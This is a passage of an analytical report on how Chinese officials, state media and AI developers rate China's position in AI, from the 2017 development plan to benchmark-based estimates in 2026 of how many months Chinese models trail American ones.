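# How Chinese officials and AI companies rate China's position in AI

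## What did China's 2017 plan promise, and how did it rate China at the time?

Artificial intelligence has been a declared national priority in China since 2017. Chinese officials and company heads regularly say in public what the country is good at in AI, what it lacks and when it might lead the world. These self-assessments come from Party leaders, above all Xi Jinping in his speeches, and from ministries, their research institutes, and the founders and chief scientists of AI companies. None of these speakers is neutral. A ministry that announces the size of the AI industry is reporting on its own work. Founders may describe a gap with American rivals because they want chips, funding or patient investors, or claim a lead because they want customers.

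This report uses four terms throughout. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in the world at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so that others can run and adapt it. Chip export controls are US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Since November 2026, they have also restricted some use of such chips abroad by Chinese companies.

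### Three steps to 2030

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It set targets for the level of China's AI technology and the size of its AI industry by three dates. The wording below comes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
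|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | above RMB 150 billion | above RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | some technologies and applications at "a world-leading level" | above RMB 400 billion | above RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | theories, technologies and applications at "world-leading levels"; China as "the world's primary AI innovation center" | above RMB 1 trillion | above RMB 10 trillion |

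The plan also called for China's AI industry to be in the "first echelon" internationally by 2020, and for the country to have its first AI laws and some capacity to assess the security of AI systems by 2025. Much of the plan concerned uses within China, including care for an ageing population, city management, the courts, defence and new sources of economic growth.

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, described it as "not a moonshot" in their accompanying analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Anyone can tell whether a moonshot has succeeded, they argued, whereas the State Council had written a long list of wishes with little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. They thought some passages were there to placate parts of the bureaucracy. But they also warned against dismissing the plan, because officials had invested political capital in it and would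 commit considerable resources to it.

### The State Council's verdict on China in 2017

The State Council began the plan by assessing China's position. It ranked the country second in the world in scientific papers published and inventions patented. It claimed that China led the world in voice recognition, which turns speech into text, and visual recognition, which identifies faces and objects in images. In more ambitious techniques, such as autonomous learning and comprehensive reasoning, it claimed only an initial capability for "leapfrog development". It also said China had a unique advantage in its combination of massive data, huge demand and an open market.

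The list of gaps is longer and includes most of what those products depend on. The State Council wrote that China still trailed the developed countries overall and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, foundational materials, components and software. It also said that Chinese research institutes and companies did not yet have international influence over the supply chain, and that the supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand".

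The strengths listed in the plan look weaker beside the gaps. China ranked second in the number of papers, but the State Council said those papers had not produced major original results in theory or algorithms. The plan gave no benchmark, named rival or figure for its claim about voice and visual recognition, so nobody could have checked that claim from the plan alone.

The plan's admissions of weakness are more believable, since a government gains little by inventing weaknesses, but they were still useful to the people who drafted them. Creemers and colleagues saw the Ministry of Science and Technology as the driving force behind the plan. They thought the ministry was losing influence and used the plan to tie AI to nearly every other major research programme. A ministry in that position needs to show that AI is promising enough to justify the effort and that China is far enough behind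 to need the money. Elsa Kania, who wrote the analysis's section on innovation, nonetheless called the list of shortcomings candid. She thought the detail and funding made the plan more than rhetoric, and that China might eventually surpass the United States.

### Goals with a test and goals without one

The industry targets are sums of money, so a statistician can in principle check whether China has met them, but the State Council gave no test for "world-leading". It set no benchmark, named no competitor to beat, appointed no judge and did not say how many branches of AI China would have to lead in. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster raised this difficulty in their part of the 2017 analysis. A Chinese company might build language software that serves Chinese speakers better than any other software serves anyone, but not necessarily be able to sell the same quality in other languages. It is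 unclear whether that would count as leadership in AI. Triolo and Webster doubted that it made much sense to speak of one nation leading in AI generally, because the field varies so much from one application to the next.

Officials sometimes set testable technical goals. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees most of the AI industry, issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists its targets. By 2020, systems for Chinese speech were to reach an average accuracy of 96%. Face recognition in complex moving scenes was to detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85% accuracy. For AI chips in data centres, the plan called for 128 trillion operations per second at a set numerical precision, with a minimum energy efficiency.

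Engineers could test each of these targets on an agreed set of recordings or images. But even though these were the most concrete goals of the period, they were fixed thresholds, so meeting them would not show whether China was ahead of other countries. For example, a speech recogniser that gets 96% of words right meets the target whether the best foreign system gets 90% or 99% right.

### What the industry figure measures

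On 2 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported the latest official figure for the industry's size, from Wei Wei, who directs the ministry's science and technology department. The core industry had passed RMB 1.2 trillion, about $179 billion, and had more than 6,600 companies.

Xinhua gave no year for the announced sum, but an earlier Xinhua report, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), matches it to 2025. The report said in March 2026 that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, had put the industry above RMB 1.2 trillion for that year. In January, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, wrote that it expected the 2025 total to exceed RMB 1.2 trillion, after more than RMB 900 billion in 2024. CAICT's annual report on the industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告*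 (2026), presents the 2024 figure as the institute's own estimate.

The result, RMB 1.2 trillion, is three times the 2017 plan's target for 2025 and exceeds its target for 2030 five years early.

How much that means depends on what "core industry" covers, which the State Council did not define alongside its targets. CAICT divides the industry into segments. According to China Daily (2026), applications made up 55% of the industry in 2025, the foundational segment 38%, and models and frameworks (the software tools for building models) 7%. An official guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), uses a similar scheme, in which the foundation consists of compute, algorithms and data, and the application layer is the use of AI in particular industries. The segment that makes the models, which is what most people have in mind when they ask who leads in AI, therefore accounts for only about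 RMB 84 billion ($12 billion) of the RMB 1.2 trillion total, although it grew by 189% in 2025.

China is only now developing rules for counting its AI industry. China Daily reported in August 2026 that CAICT had led the drafting of two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and one identifying AI companies. Statisticians had complained for years about the lack of such standards. In *人工智能统计与核算问题研究*, a paper on AI in the national accounts, Peng, Peng and Chen (2022) found no unified standard in China or abroad and warned that statistics had fallen behind practice. They proposed a satellite account, a supplement to the national accounts that would separately record what AI producers make and who uses it. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) still saw an "urgent need" to clarify what AI statistics should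 include.

The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a second institute under the same ministry, put the revenue of the "AI core sector" at RMB 4.77 trillion in 2025, as reported by Ma (2026) in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. That is about four times CAICT's estimate for the same year. CCID's series starts at RMB 2 trillion in 2023, so by its count China had reached twice the 2030 target seven years early. Yet CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), an outlook for the year published in January, used the smaller measure, citing ministry data that put the core industry above RMB 900 billion as of September 2025. CCID apparently defined the sector much more broadly in its later report, which Ma also describes as covering the "core industries for smart economy".

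Even if everyone agreed on a definition, passing the target would not show technical leadership. The target is an absolute sum set in 2017, years before chatbots made AI a mass market, and China could triple it while another country's industry grew faster. Sales are also a poor guide to who invented the technology. A hospital's purchase of diagnostic software counts towards the application segment whether the model came from Hangzhou or California, and a new data centre can add to the foundational segment whether its chips are American or Chinese.

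After announcing a figure above the 2030 target, Wei Wei said in December that the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, both of which the State Council had listed as gaps in 2017. China may have made a great deal of progress on them since then, but the ministry evidently thinks there is more to do.

### From leadership to adoption

In more recent plans, the government has shifted its numerical targets from the size of the AI industry to the spread of AI products. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI Plus" guideline for bringing AI into nearly every part of the economy and society. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and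 "smart society" by 2035.

The guideline thus sets a target adoption rate for 2030, which was once the deadline for becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre. None of its dated goals ranks China's technology against that of other countries. The closest is a promise to "take the lead" by 2027 in integrating AI with six fields, including industry, consumption and public governance, which is also about use. The strengths the State Council names have shifted towards use as well. It now lists abundant data, a complete industrial system and a wide range of places to apply AI, and no longer claims strength in voice and visual recognition.

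Adoption is easier to measure than leadership, but the State Council did not specify whether its 70% target meant a share of people, companies or devices. The ministry's published figure covers only manufacturers with an annual turnover of at least RMB 20 million. Li said more than 30% of them had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

More recent plans keep the 2017 ambition but state it more softly. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued with seven other government bodies, lists among its aims a secure supply of core AI technology and an industry among the world's largest. In March 2026 China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Its objectives for science and technology as a whole include "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year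 Plan (2026-2030)*. The chapters on AI and data contain no equivalent of the 2017 promise that China would become the world's primary innovation centre, but they call for China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

None of the five-year plan's 20 main indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which the government expects to rise to 12.5% by 2030. The 2024 baseline is 10.5%, or RMB 14.1 trillion of value added, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). These industries include much besides AI, such as the manufacture of digital products.

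The change does not mean that China has lost interest or confidence. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the five-year plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Some of that rise reflects the boom in generative AI between the two plans. The tone has also changed. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still talked about catching up with the United States. The writer Johanna Costigan, also in the forum, noted that officials rarely mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hypothetical AI that would match people across most tasks. American companies talk about it constantly. The plan does include a line about exploring routes to AGI, in a chapter otherwise about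 computing centres, algorithms and data.

The government's later plan keeps the goal of leading in research. It promises "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, basic software and other technologies by "unconventional measures". For AI, the government wants high-performance chips, dependable basic software, advances in fundamental theory and better core algorithms, and it wants universities to train more specialists in AI and chip design. The State Council had already named shortfalls in all these areas in July 2017.

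## What do Xi Jinping and Chinese officials say about China's position now?

About every six weeks, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, hears an outside expert on one subject, and Xi Jinping gives a speech. State media then publish a summary. Two of these study sessions, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025, dealt with AI, and their summaries are the closest thing to an assessment of China's AI by the Party leadership. In both, Xi called for China to master and control the technologies it depends on, above all advanced chips and basic software, a goal officials now call self-reliance.

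### From 2018 to 2025

In 2018, Xi said China had vast quantities of data and a huge market but did not claim a technical lead in AI, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He told officials to pay attention to the country's shortcomings but did not list them. He also told them that China must be in the front ranks of AI theory, train more specialists, bring AI into medicine, education and public security, and keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

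The 2025 session came three months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a reasoning model. According to Business Recorder, DeepSeek said it had trained the model with less advanced chips and at lower cost than its Western rivals. In the bilingual text of CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi this time claimed a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI capabilities and credited the Party's planning. He then conceded weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies, and told officials to face up to the gaps and redouble their efforts.

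Xi's orders were more specific than in 2018. He told China to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and to use them to build a system of AI hardware and software that it controls itself. The tools he named included tax policy, government procurement and intellectual property rights. He listed China's strengths as abundant data, a complete industrial system, a wide range of uses and a huge market. A large manufacturing country could have all four without having invented anything in AI. Xi did not say how large the gaps were or which country was ahead.

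### Differences between the translations

Translators disagree on some of Xi's wording. Where the CSIS text has him calling for China to face "gaps", CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "disparities". That difference hardly matters, but others do. CSET describes China's industrial system as "matchless", while CSIS uses "complete", which is closer to the Chinese. CSET also translates Xi's aim in AI as to "win superiority", while the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "secure a competitive edge". Xinhua also changes the "leap" in China's capabilities to an "advancement".

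CSET's translation lacks the sentence on weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. The sentence appears in the Chinese texts published by CSIS and by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. Either the translator skipped it or CSET used a different Chinese text. Readers who rely only on CSET's version will learn that Xi saw disparities, but not in which areas.

### The weaknesses that recur

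Three of the gaps the State Council listed in 2017 were still on Xi's list eight years later: basic theory, high-end chips and software.

| Area | State Council, July 2017 | Xi, October 2018 | Xi, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | lacks major original results | to be strengthened | a weakness |
| High-end chips | a gap | not named | to be mastered |
| Software | a gap | not named | basic software to be mastered |
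| Core algorithms | a gap | not named | not named |
| Equipment, materials, components | gaps | not named | not named |
| Specialists | too few | more training needed | more training needed |

The problems missing from the 2025 column may still be unsolved. "Key core technologies" is a loose phrase that can cover chipmaking equipment and materials, and the five-year plan of March 2026 names core algorithms again.

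The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China between the two sessions. This made an existing weakness more urgent and probably explains why Xi named chips in 2025 but not in 2018.

### How to read an official summary

The public sees only what state media choose to report about the study sessions, not the expert's lecture or the discussion. DigiChina's introduction to the 2018 translation cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that the sessions also send signals to lower officials, build consensus among leaders, help carry out policy and improve the leaders' image. The summaries are therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to do, but weaker evidence of China's position in AI.

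As in the 2017 plan, admitting a gap also helps justify spending. Sinocism read the passage on chips as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese competitor Huawei. But Xi has led the Party since 2012, so any gap he admitted in 2025 reflects partly on his own leadership.

In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, specialists drew different conclusions from the 2025 text. Paul Triolo thought it called for mastering chips because Chinese leaders likely see falling behind as an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leadership expects to compete by spreading AI through the economy, not by racing to AGI. Triolo's reading depends on a guess about motives, while Loke could point to the summary's emphasis on applications.

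Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The summary does not mention generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition. The summary is therefore hard to compare with company statements, which are mostly about language models.

### Ministers claim more

Ministers were more confident at the annual session of China's legislature in March 2026. In a draft English version of its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, wrote that China "now leads the world" in research and application in fields such as AI, robotics and quantum technology. The commission gave no measure of AI leadership there, and "leads" could mean first place or a place among the leaders.

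The science minister, Yin Hejun, made the narrower claim that China had "world-leading open-source large models" and new breakthroughs in chip research, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. He also put integrated circuits first among the fields in which new national projects should seek breakthroughs by 2030.

The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said Chinese open-source models ranked first in the world in downloads, which outsiders can check, according to Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026). In July an official from the same ministry said total downloads were above 10 billion, according to the Party-run newspaper Global Times (2026). These figures show that Chinese models are popular among people who want to run a model themselves, but not that the models are the best, because the leading American companies do not publish the parameters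 of their strongest models, so nobody can download them.

Xinhua added that Chinese models overtook American ones in usage in February on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. That comparison includes closed American models, but it leaves out customers who buy directly from the companies that make the models. Xinhua attributed the Chinese models' popularity mainly to their value for money.

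Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's planning agency, forecast that AI-related industries would be worth more than RMB 10 trillion by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The 2017 plan set the same target for related industries.

Observers disagreed about how confident the central government's new five-year plan sounded on AI. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the plan's tone "remarkably subdued". The commentator thought this odd because Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked models on an independent index that month. MIT FutureTech, by contrast, reported that many researchers thought the plan sounded confident. Any difference in tone between the plan and ministers' reports may come partly from the type of document, since ministers reporting on the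 past year have a reason to stress success, while a plan's drafters have to say what still needs work.

### What Xi tells scientists and what he tells foreigners

Xi's emphasis also depends on his audience, as two speeches in July 2026 show. On 8 July he told a national assembly of scientists in Beijing that China was moving from a participant in global science and technology towards "a pioneer and leader in innovation", according to China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing sci-tech innovation* (2026). He set 2035 as the date for China to become a leading country in the field.

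*Xi calls for innovation system overhaul to beat China's global tech rivals* (Liang, 2026) reports that Xi also bluntly criticised insufficient original innovation in certain fields, an "irrational talent structure" and inefficient investment in technology. The first two problems resemble gaps in the 2017 plan. The criticism of investment is harder to read as a plea for money, since it concerns how China spends what it has. These criticisms covered Chinese technology as a whole, but Xi also called the situation in AI "pressing" and asked for faster progress towards self-reliance.

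Nine days later, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai before foreign guests. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) took his attendance as a sign that AI had become a cornerstone of China's geopolitical strategy. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi described China's AI without mentioning any shortcomings. He said the core industries of the "smart economy" were worth at least RMB 1 trillion, and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes. He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and that countries should oppose stretching the concept of national security too far in AI. Xi did not name the United States, but American officials cite national security to justify the chip export controls.

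At the White House on September 24, Xi said that China and the United States both had strong AI capabilities and more room for cooperation than for competition, according to Fudan University's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward*.

In November Xi hosted the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Shenzhen. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) credited APEC's members collectively with producing large AI models. He described China's own strengths as uses of technology, saying that factory and farm robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery made the country a "super-sized innovation testing ground". This was a sales pitch to executives, and the strengths match those he had listed for the Politburo. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) asked the region's leaders for an "open, fair,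 just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in innovation. That same day, the United States issued its rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

China has reason to promote both openness abroad and self-reliance at home, because it still needs foreign chips and cannot count on getting them.

### State media on chips and models

State media are often more positive about chips. In the Global Times article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, Chen (2026) reported that more than 10 Chinese chipmakers had made their products work with a new SenseTime model on the day of its release. Engineers normally have to adapt a model to each type of chip, which takes time and money.

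The article also cites a model from the company Zhipu as a sign that developers increasingly train on domestic chips. But Zhipu's figures come from a trial of running the finished model, not training it. The model processed 62 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) on 100,000 Chinese chips. An analyst quoted in the article said that early adaptation mainly helps with running models, and that training very large ones also requires enormous computing capacity, fast memory and fast connections between processors.

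Another analyst, Ma Jihua, conceded that closer cooperation might not eliminate China's overall computing gap overnight. The concession comes from an outside commentator late in the article, under a heading about US restrictions spurring innovation. In the 2025 Politburo summary, Xi himself acknowledged a gap near the start and blamed nobody for it. A newspaper that wants to reassure customers and investors has less reason to emphasize a gap than a leader who wants officials to work harder.

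### A ranking from the science ministry's own institute

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which belongs to the science ministry, publishes a Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University. For the 2025 edition, the researchers scored 46 countries on five aspects of AI innovation. The United States came first with 77.97 points and China second with 58.01, according to The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*. The United Kingdom was third with 36.6, which put China about as far ahead of the United Kingdom as it was behind the United States.

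The American lead shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024. At that pace China would need almost ten more years to catch up, though one year's change is a weak basis for a forecast. The institute found China behind in high-value patents and venture capital. These figures measure the resources and output of a whole AI sector, so a country could trail on both and still produce an excellent model.

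ISTIC released the 2026 edition in Shanghai on the day Xi spoke there. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) covered its findings on energy supply, business use and governance, but gave no scores or ranks. A separate Chinese index of AI governance in 40 countries, released that July, also ranked China second to the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US*.

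Like the weaknesses admitted in 2017, these second places are easier to believe than the planning agency's claim that China leads the world.

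## How far behind the US labs do Chinese AI developers say they are?

Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that China had gaps in AI, but did not say how large they were. Chinese AI developers have been more specific, expressing the gap in months or years, in extra compute, and as the odds that a Chinese company will take the lead.

### Four times the compute

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said people often put Chinese AI one or two years behind American AI, but he thought the real difference was between originality and imitation. He estimated that the best Chinese developers trailed the best foreign ones by a factor of two in model design and training, and by another factor of two in how much they got out of their data.

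The two factors multiply. A developer whose design and training are half as efficient needs twice the compute for the same result. If it also has to train on twice as much data, the compute doubles again, so Liang's total was four times the compute.

Liang's factor of four could match "one or two years", depending on how fast the leaders improve. A developer with a fourfold deficit in training efficiency is two years behind if the leaders' efficiency doubles every year, and one year behind if it quadruples. Liang's estimate covered only efficiency, so a company that also had fewer chips would be further behind than the factor of four suggests.

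By the end of 2024 the lag was probably at the short end of his range or below it. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches leading open-weight models with the first proprietary model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (standard tests). On that index, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came 9.8 months after Claude 3 Opus, the American model it matched. Using a different index, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of 130 days for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous a month after V3.

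### A split panel in January 2026

Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a conference of leading Chinese AI developers, in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned there against concluding from recent open-weight releases that China had overtaken the United States. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates him as saying that "our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has a milder version, in which the gap "may not have narrowed".

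Tang was right that a Chinese company can top the open-weight rankings without being compared with the strongest American models. But anyone who pays for access can still test a closed model, so only unreleased models can't be compared. His argument is a good reason to be unsure how large the gap is, but it does not show that the gap is growing.

Later that day the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked four panellists how likely it was that "the world's most advanced AI company" would be Chinese in three to five years (2029 to 2031).

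| Panellist | Answer in ChinaTalk | Answer in Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "quite high" | "highly likely" |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20%, which is "already very optimistic" | 20%, which he considers optimistic |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | no figure; expects many successful consumer products | no figure; the same |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | no figure; a gap in research, but conditions improving | no figure; the same |

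Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a dangerous question. He first said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute, and he answered the question with a number only when Li pressed him.

The news aggregator Particle.news ran the headline *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S*. In both translations, Lin says 20%, not less. More importantly, the headline attributed one man's estimate to Chinese AI leaders in general, although Yao had just told the same audience that the chance was high. The summary beneath it also described the forecast as being about surpassing OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but Li named neither in the question.

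Earlier in the discussion, Li asked which company was most likely to lead if a new approach to AI emerged by 2027, and Yao picked OpenAI, according to Geopolitechs. This is compatible with his other answer, because he expected Chinese teams to copy a proven method quickly and then improve on it.

These forecasts are also weak evidence of the size of the gap at the time, because a Chinese company could stay three months behind for five years without ever leading.

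According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said that Kimi K2 beat OpenAI on core benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Two months earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested a version of that model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had seen, but OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on seven of the eight tests. Kimi scored 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8 on a mathematics test, but 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5 on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI did not use Humanity's Last Exam, so its results do not contradict Yang's claim, but they show that a company can make its model look much stronger by choosing which benchmarks to mention.

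### DeepSeek V4: three to six months or eight?

In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro, the strongest of its new models, trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The estimate appears in the models' technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The estimate covers only reasoning, which mostly means mathematics, science and programming problems. DeepSeek's researchers found that V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and inferred the lag from those results. They did not estimate a lag in months for factual knowledge, where V4 Pro answered 57.9% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On agent tasks, they described V4 Pro as slightly worse than the best closed models.

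DeepSeek chose the benchmarks and used its own software to test V4 Pro on programming tasks. It also built one of the tests, using 114 problems from 14 online programming contests. V4 Pro earned a rating of 3,206 on that test, just above GPT-5.4's 3,168.

CAISI (2026) tested the same model that month and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Its evaluators used nine benchmarks in five fields. They combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

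p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. The evaluators can then look up when an American model first had the same capability as V4 Pro.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

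The individual results are less uniform than that example suggests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
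| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | moving programs to another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

In mathematics, V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. V4 Pro fell far behind on the last three tests in the table. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used are not public, so a developer could hardly have trained on them. That may explain part of the difference from DeepSeek's results, but not the poor hacking score, because CAISI took those challenges from a university's hacking platform. V4 Pro may have been weaker at hacking.

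There are several objections to CAISI's method. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, out of nine, carry half the weight. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The formula describes a model's ability with a single number, which suits V4 Pro badly because it was excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking.

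The measured gap also depends on testing conditions. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's tests and 74% in CAISI's, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only from 80.8% to 79%. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits. Either CAISI's conditions lowered V4 Pro's score more than Claude's, or DeepSeek's conditions raised its score. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built and had not yet described in detail. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which administers the chip export controls and so has an interest in how far behind China appears.

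But CAISI took some precautions that DeepSeek did not report taking. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in running the model. CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably the better one for V4 Pro's overall ability, though DeepSeek's figure is reasonable for the narrower range of skills it covers.

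*How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found almost the same split, with open-weight models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

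*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Outside measurements of the model's lag ranged from about two months to eight, and DeepSeek's own estimate fell in between.

### How a 3% gap can mean months

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figures came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave a figure of 6% for June.

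The 3% is a difference in scores on one benchmark, LiveBench. According to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score.

A lag in months measures how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's score. Dividing the score gap by the rate at which the best American score has been rising gives this lag. A gap of 2.3 points is a lag of a little over two months if the best American score rises by one point a month, but almost eight months if it rises by 0.3 points a month.

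When models score close to the maximum, small gaps can hide real differences in ability, because only the hardest questions are left and scores usually rise slowly. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. V4 Pro was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 in CAISI's three mathematics tests, but CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

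The 3% gap also compares only the best model from each country. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported that Chinese models "held three places", while 凤凰网 wrote in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) that there were "only" three. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the figures, warned that such rankings change.

In the same China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, said that China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek emerged and had since cut the gap to two to three months. The article gave no measurement to support either figure. A gap of two to three months is consistent with the more favourable index results for V4 Pro, but not with CAISI's.

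### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

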